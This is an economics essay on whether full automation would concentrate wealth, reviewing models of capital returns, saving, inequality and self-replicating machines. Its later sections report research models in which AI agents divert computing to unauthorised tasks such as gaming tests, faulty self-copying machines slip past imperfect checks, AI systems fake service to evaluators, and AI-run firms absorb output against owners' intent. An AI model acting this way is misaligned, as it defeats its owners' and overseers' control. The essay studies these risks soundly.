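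These figures leave out most AI hardware, because the United States imports it. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year up to 2023. An imported server counts as investment, but the same amount is subtracted as an import, so it adds nothing to GDP when it arrives. In Korinek's terms, American machine absorption has risen sharply, but much of the production happens in Asia, and American statistics don't count the workers it requires.

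Parts of the supply chain need few workers. Mining companies run driverless trucks, chip plants carry wafers between machines on overhead tracks, and a solar farm needs only a small crew once it is running. But people still build solar farms, repair the trucks, install the chip-making machines and wire the data centres. The data-centre boom is keeping construction and manufacturing busy, and a manager in Chicago told the Federal Reserve that the industry would otherwise be in recession.

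In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) distinguishes four things "robots building robots" can mean: machines that need fewer people to run them, machines that overcome shortages of energy and materials, machines that are cheaper to build and replace, and machines that owners can easily move to wherever they earn most. All four increase the stock of capital. A factory could achieve any of the last three and still employ people, so a fall in the price of robots is weak evidence that robots can reproduce.

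Albrecht also argues that fast progress can itself discourage investment in AI, because each new generation makes the last one less valuable. Suppose a server costs 100, the money could have earned 5% elsewhere, and physical wear reduces the server's value by 5 in the first year. If the arrival of better servers reduces its value by another 30, the owner must earn 40 that year to break even. An office building at the same price, with 3 of wear and no other loss of value, has to earn only 8.

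Obsolescence limits profit and could discourage investors, but it does not limit what machines can physically do, and an outdated server still works. In the replication formula, sA − d, the wear term d counts machines that stop running, not machines that have merely become cheap. Obsolescence slows replication only if owners scrap working machines or decide that new ones are not worth buying.

### Looking for full automation in the data

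Trammell and Patel propose a test based on growth. If production no longer depended on human work, capital could accumulate without running short of workers, and every improvement in machines would permanently raise the growth rate. The most advanced economies have instead grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries. The latest American figures fit that record. Productivity in nonfarm business has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947.

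Steady growth is good evidence that machines do not yet reproduce themselves on a scale that matters, but much weaker evidence about how soon they might. In Ray and Mookherjee's example, an economy whose robots can only just replicate would look the same for a very long time as one whose robots fall just short.

The labour share is an even poorer guide, because it can fall a long way without leading to full automation. Albrecht describes a future in which capital's share rises to 60% or 70% and then settles, because the return on additional machines has dropped to the lowest level savers will accept. Higher taxes or a few dominant firms could also lower labour's share without any automation.

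Labour's share can also rise as automation advances. Suppose a product costs 100, of which 60 pays for human work and 40 for machines, and it always needs both in the same amounts. If machines become 100 times cheaper, the product costs 60.4 and labour receives 99% of that. Each hour of work also buys about two-thirds more of the product than before. Workers are better off by both measures, but only one kind of task still requires them. If a machine could then do that task at almost no cost, labour's share could fall from 99% to almost zero without warning.

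## Could people live on what they own?

If labour's share fell almost to zero but property law held, people with enough shares could live on the income from them. Suppose a woman owns $200,000 of shares that return 10% a year after inflation. She spends half of the return, which is $10,000 in the first year, and reinvests the rest. Her shares and her spending then grow by 5% a year, doubling about every 14 years. After 30 years she spends about $43,000 a year.

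If the whole economy grew by 10% a year over those 30 years, her claim would quadruple in absolute terms but shrink by three-quarters as a share of the economy. The early years would be the hardest, because $10,000 is too little to live on in most American cities at today's prices. A higher return would help, and Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be "many times higher than 5%". At 30%, she would start with $30,000 a year, and that amount would double about every five years.

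### Who owns enough to live on?

Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that this share is the highest since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989. The poorer half of households hold 2.3% of the wealth.

Total US household wealth would be enough for everyone if people owned it equally. According to CBS News, the richest 1% held about $55 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, or 31.7% of the total. That implies a total of about $174 trillion, or $1.3 million for each of roughly 130 million households. Households in the poorer half actually average about $60,000. The richest 0.1% average more than $200 million, according to Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026). Half of a 10% return on $200 million would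 be $10 million a year.

Shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1% owned 54% of the public stock held by American households in 2023, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6% and the bottom half owned 1%. The 54% figure is probably a little too high. A March 2024 correction to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* changed the estimates for shares, which now put the top 1% at 49.5% for the end of 2023. By October 2026 the top 1% owned more than half, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The Federal Reserve estimates that the bottom half held 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026.

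Many Americans own shares only through a retirement account, and some statistics leave those accounts out. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top 10% own 88% of the market, but that figure counts only shares held outside retirement accounts. With retirement accounts and funds included, 58% of families held some stock in 2022, according to *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026), but the median holding in the bottom half was $12,600. Under the assumptions of the example above, $12,600 would pay $630 in the first year, and the annual payment would take 57 years to reach $10,000.

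Ownership has not clearly spread since then. The fraction of families that own stocks directly fell from 21% in 2022 to 19% in 2025, though the typical holding among those families rose by 83% to $30,000 (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that most families' net worth rose moderately, while a growing group appeared to be under financial stress. The median wealth of Black households fell by a quarter in those three years, while nearly every other group gained (DeSilver, *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter*, 2026).

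### When saving no longer narrows the gap

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow indefinitely, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel wrote that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

They argue that in the past, the saving of the rich corrected itself. They compare capital to water in a desert. If the owners of the oases keep digging new ones, the price of water falls so far that the owners together earn less than before, while everyone else gets cheap water.

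The same thing happens in the earlier constant-elasticity example, where doubling the capital stock lowers total capital income from 40 to 31 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but raises it to 66 if the elasticity is 2. Once machines can do people's work, adding more no longer makes human work scarce, so owners can keep accumulating capital without bidding up wages. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever is wealthiest when automation arrives, or to their heirs.

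The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from property and every kind of property paid the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth. Its Gini coefficient would then be 0.75, above the highest on record for any country's income, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

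Trammell and Patel expect the actual figure to go higher still, because different kinds of property will not pay the same return.

### Houses and private companies

The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from automation. It does not help anyone make robots or generate power, and the very rich will not compete to buy ordinary houses around Kansas City. Most of its value comes from the building, which slowly wears out, or from being near other people. The land is often worth little, and the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

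If the woman in the example had $100,000 in shares and $100,000 in her home, she would have $5,000 to spend in the first year instead of $10,000. But she would pay less for housing, perhaps nothing beyond taxes and repairs. I think Trammell and Patel are right that a house is a poor claim on growth, but they give little weight to its value as protection against poverty. A paid-off house keeps providing shelter even if it becomes a tiny fraction of the economy.

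Shares in listed companies should do better, although their prices may fall even as their dividends rise, because higher interest rates make any given stream of dividends worth less today. A price fall would mostly hurt people who had to sell their shares rather than live on the dividends. Americans are unusually exposed to this, since stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

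However, a company's fastest growth often happens before it lists its shares, when the gains go mainly to founders, early employees and large investors. Trammell and Patel find that private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of assets like proprietary technology, which outsiders find hard to value and a company may not want to describe in public. Small investors cannot investigate such a company themselves, so they offer less for its shares than a large fund would.

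If listed shares return 10% a year and private ones 15%, $1,000 grows over 30 years to about $17,000 in listed shares and about $66,000 in private ones. The small investor is much richer than before but far behind those who hold private shares. Some of the private gains do reach small investors, because listed companies such as Microsoft own stakes in private ones. Trammell and Patel also allow that AI might make it cheaper to value companies or to pool small savings, but they doubt that this would close the gap entirely.

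### Countries whose main resource is labour

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel's explanation is that poor countries were using their labour badly, and importing modern equipment and methods makes their workers more productive quickly. Rich countries, by contrast, need new technology to grow.

Suppose a rich country has ten times as much capital per person as a poor one. If capital receives 40% of income and the elasticity of substitution is one, its income per person is only about 2.5 times as high. A machine also earns about four times as much in the poor country, because more workers are available for each machine, so investors have a reason to build there. If machines need no workers, a machine earns the same in both places. The income gap is tenfold, and investors no longer have that reason to favour the poor country.

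People in a poor country could still grow richer at the same rate as people elsewhere if they saved as much, but they would lose the means of catching up. Those who owned nothing would lose more, since a foreign company might build a factory next to them and employ nobody there.

Natural resources could help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, so poor countries would receive only a small share of that income even if they owned all of them. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

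### How high returns have to stay

Trammell and Patel's conclusions depend on capital growing without limit. Albrecht objects that easy substitution between capital and labour is not enough for such growth; the return on one more machine must exceed depreciation by enough to persuade people to keep saving, however many machines already exist.

The constant-elasticity example can illustrate his point. Let the elasticity be 2 and suppose the initial capital is worth 250, so that its income of 40 is a return of 16%. As capital accumulates, the return falls, but never below 6.4%. If 5% of capital wears out each year and savers want 3% for waiting, they stop adding capital when the return has fallen to 8%:

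| | Start | When accumulation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 250 | 9,000 |
| Output | 100 | 900 |
| Capital share | 40% | 80% |
| Total wages | 60 | 180 |

Workers lose most of their share of income but still earn three times as much. If savers wanted only 1% for waiting, the minimum return would be 6%. The actual return would never fall that low, and labour's share would shrink towards zero.

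Albrecht thinks the minimum return on capital could be far higher for AI hardware, because the machines become obsolete quickly. If depreciation is 30% and compensation for waiting is 3%, capital would have to return more than 33% forever.

Trammell and Patel expect high returns because robots can multiply without running short of human workers, and because natural resources are still a minor cost. Binder's doubling time of about a year and a half, with everything reinvested, supports their view for the early stages. That is growth of nearly 60% a year after allowing for physical wear, and von Neumann's result implies that the interest rate would be about as high.

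"For ever" is harder to defend, and Trammell and Patel make little attempt to do so. They expect the share of income that goes to natural resources to rise to 100% if the economy eventually fills the world with solar panels and robot factories. Returns on further machines would then fall, and accumulation would stop, as Albrecht says, but wages would not recover. Workers keep a large share in the table because human work becomes scarce. If land or energy becomes scarce instead, and machines can still do every job, the income goes to whoever owns the land and energy.

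### Whether ownership matters when goods are plentiful

The technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He argues that if AI can do everything, then everyone can have everything, and it hardly matters who owns the robots. He also finds it odd to imagine that AI this powerful would still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He expects ideas about property to change a lot if such abundance arrives.

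Thompson is right that small holdings would buy more if goods became very cheap. If prices fell a hundredfold, $630 would buy what $63,000 buys today. But the quarter of Americans without wealth could not buy even very cheap goods if they had no income. Robots could provide for everyone, though their owners might not use them that way, and people without wealth would depend on gifts, public services or transfers.

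He also expects new kinds of work. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later only 1% did, and the rest had moved into jobs that would have been hard to imagine in 1810. Like Imas, he thinks people will keep wanting things from other people. If so, wages will not vanish and ownership will matter less.

Thompson's most interesting complaint is that Trammell and Patel are inconsistent. He reads them as worrying that people whose needs are all met will resent those who have more. If people remain envious, he says, they should also still prefer other humans, which creates jobs. That is a fair reply to someone concerned only with relative claims, but it does not help a household that has no claim at all.

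### Saving without wages

Most people who own shares bought them out of wages. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff built a model around this fact in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012). In the model, smart machines replace young, unskilled workers and make older, skilled ones more productive. The old also own the machines, so they gain both as workers and as owners. The young earn less, so they save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation then starts with fewer machines and less skill, and earns even lower wages.

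A simplified example with no skills has the same spiral. Each generation works when young, saves half its wages as capital, and lives on that capital when old, leaving nothing behind. New technology then raises output by a tenth but cuts labour's share from 50% to 30%:

| Generation | Capital | Output | Wages | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| First | 25 | 110 | 33 | 16.5 |
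| Second | 16.5 | 82 | 25 | 12 |
| Third | 12 | 67 | 20 | 10 |
| Eventually | 6 | 42 | 12.5 | 6 |

The first generation of owners receives 77 instead of 50. Everyone after them is poorer, and output eventually falls to less than half of what it was, despite the better technology. Sachs and Kotlikoff show that transfers from old to young can leave every generation better off. In the example, if each generation of owners gives 17 to the young, wages and transfers together stay at 50, the young still save 25, and output stays at 110. The owners keep 60, more than they had before the new technology.

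*Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Sachs, applies the idea to software. High-tech workers write code that keeps working after they finish. When code starts to last longer, the economy booms at first, but the stock of old code then grows until firms need fewer people to write new code. High-tech workers' wages fall, the young save less, and the shrinking capital stock lowers other workers' wages too. Benzell and his co-authors describe this as machines undermining their customer base, but in the model a lack of saving causes the decline.

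Capital shrinks in these models, while Trammell and Patel predict that it will grow without limit. They differ mainly because the old consume their wealth in the two earlier models, whereas Trammell and Patel assume that many owners will reinvest and leave the machines to their heirs. If owners do this, the capital stock can grow without any saving from wages, which Edhan and Hellman call breakaway.

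The young would then depend on what their parents gave them. After 30 years, the woman with $200,000 has about $860,000. If she leaves it to two children, each starts with more than twice what she had. If she spends it, they start with nothing and have no wages to save from. Trammell and Patel think a family could almost never recover from that spending.

They also expect the wealth gap between age groups to widen unless parents pass on wealth well before they die. The gap is already growing in the United States. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, families headed by someone aged 75 or older were the wealthiest, while the youngest families' wealth had fallen over three years, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026).

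### Buying shares before automation arrives

People who still earn wages could prepare by buying shares in AI companies now. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models what this insurance would cost. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden advance in AI. The advance raises total consumption by half but halves the ordinary household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. The owners of private AI companies gain the rest. Households cannot buy into those companies, so they buy listed AI stocks as a partial substitute.

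If the yearly chance of such an advance is 1% and there is no risk of extinction, AI stocks cost 26.5 times their annual dividends and other stocks 13.3 times. Here is what $10,000 would buy in Chen's model, ignoring ordinary growth:

| | Dividends now | Dividends after the advance |
|---|---|---|
| AI stocks | $377 | $1,208 |
| Other stocks | $752 | $902 |

The buyer of AI stocks gives up half of her dividends now to receive a third more if the advance happens. That may be worthwhile for someone who fears losing her job, but it is expensive, and she would need a large holding to replace her salary. Chen's results also imply that, extinction risk aside, very risk-averse households might rather pay to block AI development than live with a loss they cannot insure against, even if a good outcome is more likely than a bad one.

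Everyone might also try to save at once. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that AI will one day replace all workers and that each household will then control AI labour in proportion to its wealth. A household that is 10% richer on that day gets 10% more AI labour. Each household therefore saves to get ahead of the others, but since they all do, nobody's share changes. They would all have been better off agreeing to save less.

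This race raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%, depending on how soon people expect AI to arrive. Households will not lend at low rates when owning capital also brings a claim on future AI labour. At first they save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme.

The total amount of AI labour in Maresca's model is fixed, so one household can gain only if another loses. If machines can build more machines, a late saver can still buy some, but only while she has an income to save from. Maresca also gives every household the same wealth at the start, and they all end up with equal shares. Actual households start from the unequal distribution described above, and those that need their whole wage for rent and food have nothing left to invest.

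## Would owners who consume be outgrown by those who reinvest everything?

In Maresca's model, every household races to save and none gets ahead. The race would end differently if one saver never had to spend anything. Suppose people hold 99% of all capital, an automated system holds the other 1%, and all capital returns 10% a year. People spend 4% of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows by 6%. The system reinvests everything and grows by 10%. With continuous compounding and a starting total of 100, the results are these:

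| Year | Human wealth | System's wealth | Human share | Human spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% | 4 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 150 | 93% | 80 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 22,000 | 64% | 1,600 |
| 150 | 800,000 | 3.3 million | 20% | 32,000 |
| 200 | 16 million | 485 million | 3% | 640,000 |

The system's wealth catches up with human wealth after about 115 years. By then, human wealth and spending have each grown nearly a thousandfold, even though the human share of total wealth has shrunk throughout.

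The timing follows from a short formula:

years to draw level = ln(human wealth ÷ system's wealth) ÷ fraction of wealth people spend each year

The return on capital does not affect how long this takes, because both sides earn it, but it does determine whether people's wealth grows or shrinks in absolute terms. With a return of 5%, human wealth would only triple in those 115 years, and with a return of 3% it would fall by two-thirds. If the system began with 0.01% of capital instead of 1%, the time needed would only double, to 230 years.

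If capital returned 100% a year and people spent two-fifths of that, the system that reinvests everything would catch up with them in under 12 years. Whether people would spend that much depends on how impatient they are, which economists measure with a discount rate, and on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. Suppose their discount rate is 2% and they earn 100% a year. If doubling their consumption halves the value they get from a little more, then under the standard theory they spend 2% of their wealth a year, and the system needs 230 years to catch up. If doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, they spend 51%, because they will soon be so rich that they gain little by waiting, and the system needs nine years.

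People might also stop raising their spending at some point. If they kept spending 4 a year in the first example, however rich they became, their share would fall from 99% to about 98% and stay there. Owners' share keeps falling only if their spending grows as fast as their wealth.

### Patience, accuracy and risk

In 1928, Frank Ramsey conjectured that an economy of people who discount the future at different rates would split into two classes, with the thrifty living as well as anyone could and everyone else living at subsistence. Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. In the long-run steady state of his model, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

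Suppose one household has a discount rate of 3% and another has 5%. When capital returns 4%, the first household saves and the second spends down its wealth. The first household's saving gradually lowers the return to 3%, at which point that household has no reason to save more. The second household still prefers to spend at that return, so it eventually has no capital left.

Becker's impatient households can live on wages because people in his model cannot borrow against future pay. If machines did all the work, those households would have neither capital nor wages.

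The impatient lose capital in absolute terms in Becker's economy, whereas in the opening example they keep getting richer. The difference comes from the return on capital, which falls in his model as capital accumulates. Self-replicating machines could keep the return high for a long time. But if land or energy eventually limited them, a system that reinvested everything would go on adding machines until the return reached zero. People who still spent 4% of their wealth a year would then lose half of it every 17 years.

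An investor's share of wealth depends on accurate beliefs as well as patience. The economist Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that, among equally patient investors, markets shift wealth towards those with accurate beliefs. Lawrence Blume and David Easley reached similar results in a series of papers that also considered differences in patience, and found that an investor can make up for poor forecasts by being more patient.

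Suppose each year brings a boom or a slump with equal probability, but people think the chance of a boom is 60%. In the simplest version of the theory, this mistake slows the growth of their wealth as much as spending another 2% of it every year. If the automated system used the true odds, its wealth would match theirs in 77 years instead of 115. People could avoid this loss by taking good advice, and Trammell and Patel expect that people with the same budget will eventually be able to buy equally good advice from AI.

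An investor can also lose ground by taking too little risk, or too much. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the stake that maximises the average growth rate of wealth over many bets. Take a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. The rule says to stake 20% of one's wealth each time:

| Stake | Average gain per bet | Typical wealth after 100 bets, starting from 1 |
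|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 8% | 0.8 |

Staking 40% gives the highest average only because a few very lucky gamblers become enormously rich. The typical gambler ends up with less than she started with.

Trammell and Patel apply the Kelly rule to a fully automated economy. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. They say that to hold a lasting share of the world's wealth, an investor must also start out very rich, save nearly everything, and be able to bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. The two advise people of ordinary means who want such a share to take unusually large risks, but warn that most who try will go bust.

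Attitudes to risk matter much less in Sandroni's model, because a cautious investor can compensate by saving more. But his model does not have the explosive growth that Trammell and Patel assume.

### Where the theory could fail

Sandroni's result requires complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. Blume and Easley showed that when markets are incomplete, investors with wrong beliefs can survive and even prosper, for instance because excessive optimism leads them to save more. Real markets are far from complete. Nobody can buy insurance against their profession becoming obsolete, and small investors cannot buy shares in most private AI companies.

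Taxes could also keep the reinvestor from outgrowing owners who consume. In the opening example, a yearly tax of 4% on the system's wealth would slow its growth to 6%, the same rate as people's wealth, even if the government wasted the money. The theory also assumes that title to property stays secure for centuries, despite wars, revolutions and expropriation.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that owners never change, since a patient founder may have impatient grandchildren. According to Trammell and Patel, occasional splurges have been an important limit on how long family fortunes last, and in an automated economy they would be the only limit. Trammell and Patel also note that AI agents may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy, so an AI system might avoid such splurges.

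### Who could reinvest everything?

A family trust could come close. Trammell and Patel observe that complex trusts already let people leave wealth to their descendants without the right to spend it quickly. They expect such trusts and slow-spending charitable foundations to receive a growing share of income. American foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets each year, but if capital returned 30%, a foundation that spent only the minimum would still grow by about 25% a year. (Trammell and Patel also consider a spending requirement for individuals.)

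A trust has human beneficiaries, so its growth does not reduce the human share of wealth. But its growth concentrates that share among a few families, and the trust limits what even they can spend.

A firm that retains all its earnings is a harder case. If people own its shares and can demand a dividend, its growth adds to their wealth, so it isn't outgrowing them. If the firm never pays out, people as a group receive nothing, and buyers would pay little for the shares once they realised no dividend would ever come.

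Such a firm might become very large. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that many obstacles to unlimited growth come from people, who communicate slowly and often dislike their work. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and their designers could try to train them not to shirk. If firms run by AI agents face fewer of these obstacles, they will have more profitable ways to use retained earnings.

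The last candidate is an AI system that controls assets itself, perhaps through a legal entity such as the proposed A-corp. One reader of Trammell and Patel's essay argued that capital will end up with such systems by default, because fast technological change keeps creating new kinds of capital and AI systems will know better than people which kinds to buy. This argument is more about returns than saving. An AI system that earned 12% while people earned 10% and spent 4% would catch up in 77 years.

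### Ownership without control

An AI system can reinvest everything without legal title if it controls what happens to the output. Suppose people own all of a company, and the AI that manages it puts all the company's profit into more machines. The human share is legally 100%, but in Korinek's terms machines absorb everything it earns.

Owners could normally prevent this by giving the manager different instructions. Hadfield and Koh compare the relationship between a designer and an AI agent to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every situation in advance. The designer specifies rewards, but the agent may learn to pursue something the designer did not intend. Hadfield and Koh conclude that, with AI agents, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

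*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines whether market prices could restrain such agents. In Pinter's model, people own every firm, but an AI agent in each firm divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The owner keeps formal authority over the agent but cannot reverse its decision once it has used the capacity.

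Prices can restrain the agent because it gives some weight to its firm's profit. When agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so the agents divert less than they otherwise would.

But diversion also makes a shared disaster more likely, for example if agents attack systems outside their own firms. Such a disaster destroys profits without reducing an agent's reward for the unauthorised task, so agents who expect one have less reason to do useful work, which makes it more likely still. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle with 3%, 35% or 87% of its capacity diverted. The chance of a disaster that destroys 99% of output is about 14% at the lowest level of diversion and 99% at the highest, even though people have the same legal rights in both cases.

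Pinter asked several AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply diversion of 1% to 7% and a single outcome for the economy. These guesses are weak evidence about how future AI agents will behave.

The restraint from wages would also weaken as machines took over human tasks. In a version of the model with constant returns, a 1% fall in useful capacity raises the value of the remaining capacity by 0.65% if people still do 65% of tasks, and not at all if people do none. However, automation also raises the initial value of useful AI work. When Pinter lowers the human share of tasks from 65% to 55%, diversion falls from 11% to 7% of capacity, while wages fall by 11%.

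### Machines that make only machines

Pinter holds the agents' goals fixed. If AI systems have different goals and some multiply faster than others, the mix of goals could change even if no single system's goals do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined some beings that use part of their resources for things people value for their own sake, such as art, friendship and dancing, and others that use everything to survive and multiply. He argued that in open competition the second kind would gradually take over. The result could be a technologically advanced society with nobody in it whose welfare mattered. Bostrom thought preventing this might require a "singleton", a single authority able to control competition everywhere.

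His argument resembles the opening arithmetic, with enjoyment in place of spending. Like that arithmetic, it does not explain why the owners of the resources would let those who multiply faster have them.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) addresses this question with a market model in which people own all the firms and all the electricity. Each machine wears out after one round of production. Its software determines how much of its output becomes new machines and copies itself onto each of them. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it.

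Suppose the supply of electricity is 100 and output is 4 × machines × electricity ÷ (machines + electricity). Each number of machines then leaves a different amount for people:

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The economy in the first row is best for people. Each machine makes exactly one copy of itself and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. But a copying error might produce software that makes 1.01 copies. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, they give both kinds the same electricity, and the faulty kind spreads. Only the economy in the last row is stable. People still own everything in it, but machines and electricity have a price of zero, and nothing is left to consume.

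If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then have no reason to run those machines, so the machines die out. This works only if those machines sell for less, because at a uniform price the faulty ones spread even when buyers have perfect information.

Ely and Szentes's most striking result is that anything short of perfect information leads to the bottom row. Suppose buyers see how many copies each machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 either way and large errors rarer than small ones. They destroy the output of any machine whose reading is too high for a normal one. With errors that taper off evenly towards the limit, the results are these:

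| Copies per machine | Chance that buyers detect it | Surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

Buyers stop the large deviation but not the small one. If they measured ten times more accurately, an even smaller deviation would get through.

The theorem identifies where the economy can settle, but not how long that would take. In the example, people would have a long time to notice that something was wrong. If one machine in a million were faulty at the start, the faulty machines would need about 2,800 generations to become as numerous as the normal ones. With measurements ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading error would need about 280,000 generations.

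The result also depends on how rare large measurement errors are. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect 5% of the machines that make 1.01 copies, and destroying their output would be enough to stop them.

More importantly, nobody in the model can write or repair software. Real owners could keep a verified copy of the original program and install it on every new machine, so errors would never build up. Ely and Szentes's result is therefore most worrying for an economy in which people no longer understand the software or control its installation.

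### AI that depends on people for repairs

Competition does not always favour the system that spends nothing on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that share the same software and infrastructure, so one failure can disable them all.

Each AI system in a family of copies either spends some of its resources on serving people or puts everything into making more copies. After a shared failure, people repair the AI systems, and they prefer to repair those that served them. A family that never helps anyone grows fastest in normal times, but it dies out at the first failure if people can tell that it never helped.

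The best mix follows the same logic as the Kelly rule. A family gives up some growth in good times to avoid ruin in bad ones, and the mix with the highest average growth rate eventually dominates. When people offer only repairs and no other reward, Lo and Zhao's formula for the share of copies that serve people is:

share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation of AI, c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by serving people, s is how accurately people direct their repairs, and h is the AI's ability to repair itself relative to people's ability to repair it. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero. With a 2% chance of failure and a cost of 10%, the results are these:

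| Accuracy of human repairs | AI's own repair ability, relative to people's | Share of copies serving people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 21% | 0 |

Competition thus stops favouring service to people well before AI can do without their help. In the last row, people are still about five times as good as the AI at repairs.

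Repairs have this effect only because people choose whom to help. Making humanity richer or healthier benefits every AI family, including those that contribute nothing, so it gives no family an advantage over its rivals.

Lo and Zhao describe several ways the arrangement could break down. AI families could invest in repairing themselves, and once that protected them with fewer resources than serving people, they would abruptly stop serving. If the number of AI systems grew while the number of human repairers did not, each system would receive less help and have less to gain from earning it. People might also stop checking which systems deserve repair, because checking takes resources and everyone shares the benefits.

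While people still decide which systems to copy, they can penalise those that serve only themselves, but harsher penalties are not always better. Suppose serving people reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking it reduces growth by 15%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. Honest systems then grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. If the penalty is smaller, systems that ignore people grow fastest. If it is larger, fakers do, because honest systems lose too much growth to mistaken penalties.

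AI systems may also keep serving people after the conditions that led them to do so have ended. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, Lo and Zhao find that most systems still serve people a generation later. The population typically takes 12 to 45 human generations to approach its long-run mix, in which, in one case, only 20% of systems serve people. But in another example, where people repair all systems alike, the ratio of systems that always serve people to selfish ones falls by more than 90% within one human generation.

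These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Lo and Zhao assume that selfish AI harms human population growth, without modelling production or property, and they acknowledge that the key quantities are hard to estimate.

How far any of these selection models apply depends on who decides which systems multiply. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* responds to the broader claim that natural selection will give AI drives for survival and dominance by arguing that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. When a company trains a new model, tests it and decides whether to sell it, the process looks more like breeding than natural selection, and the company can reject a system that wastes its owners' money. An AI system that could pay for its own chips and electricity would no longer need the company's approval.

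## Could machines bid away the land and energy that people need?

An AI system that paid for its own electricity would compete with people for it. As long as builders can add power stations, nobody has to go without for long. But nobody can make more land or sunlight, and people need both to grow food. If machines or their owners outbid everyone else for land and sunlight, people could end up worse off than before even as total output kept rising.

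### Ricardo's machine

The classical economist David Ricardo gave an early example of a machine that leaves workers with less to live on in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He had long believed that machinery benefited everyone, but he admitted in that chapter that he had been wrong about workers.

In his example, a capitalist has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessaries, with which he pays his workers. They produce £15,000 of necessaries a year. He consumes £2,000 of this as profit and uses the rest to pay workers the next year. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500. After that, a smaller workforce uses the machine to produce £7,500 of necessaries a year:

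| | Before | Year of building | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left to pay workers next year | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

The capitalist is no worse off, but he can employ only 42% as many workers. The surplus in the classical sense is still £2,000, and only the part of output that fed the workers has shrunk.

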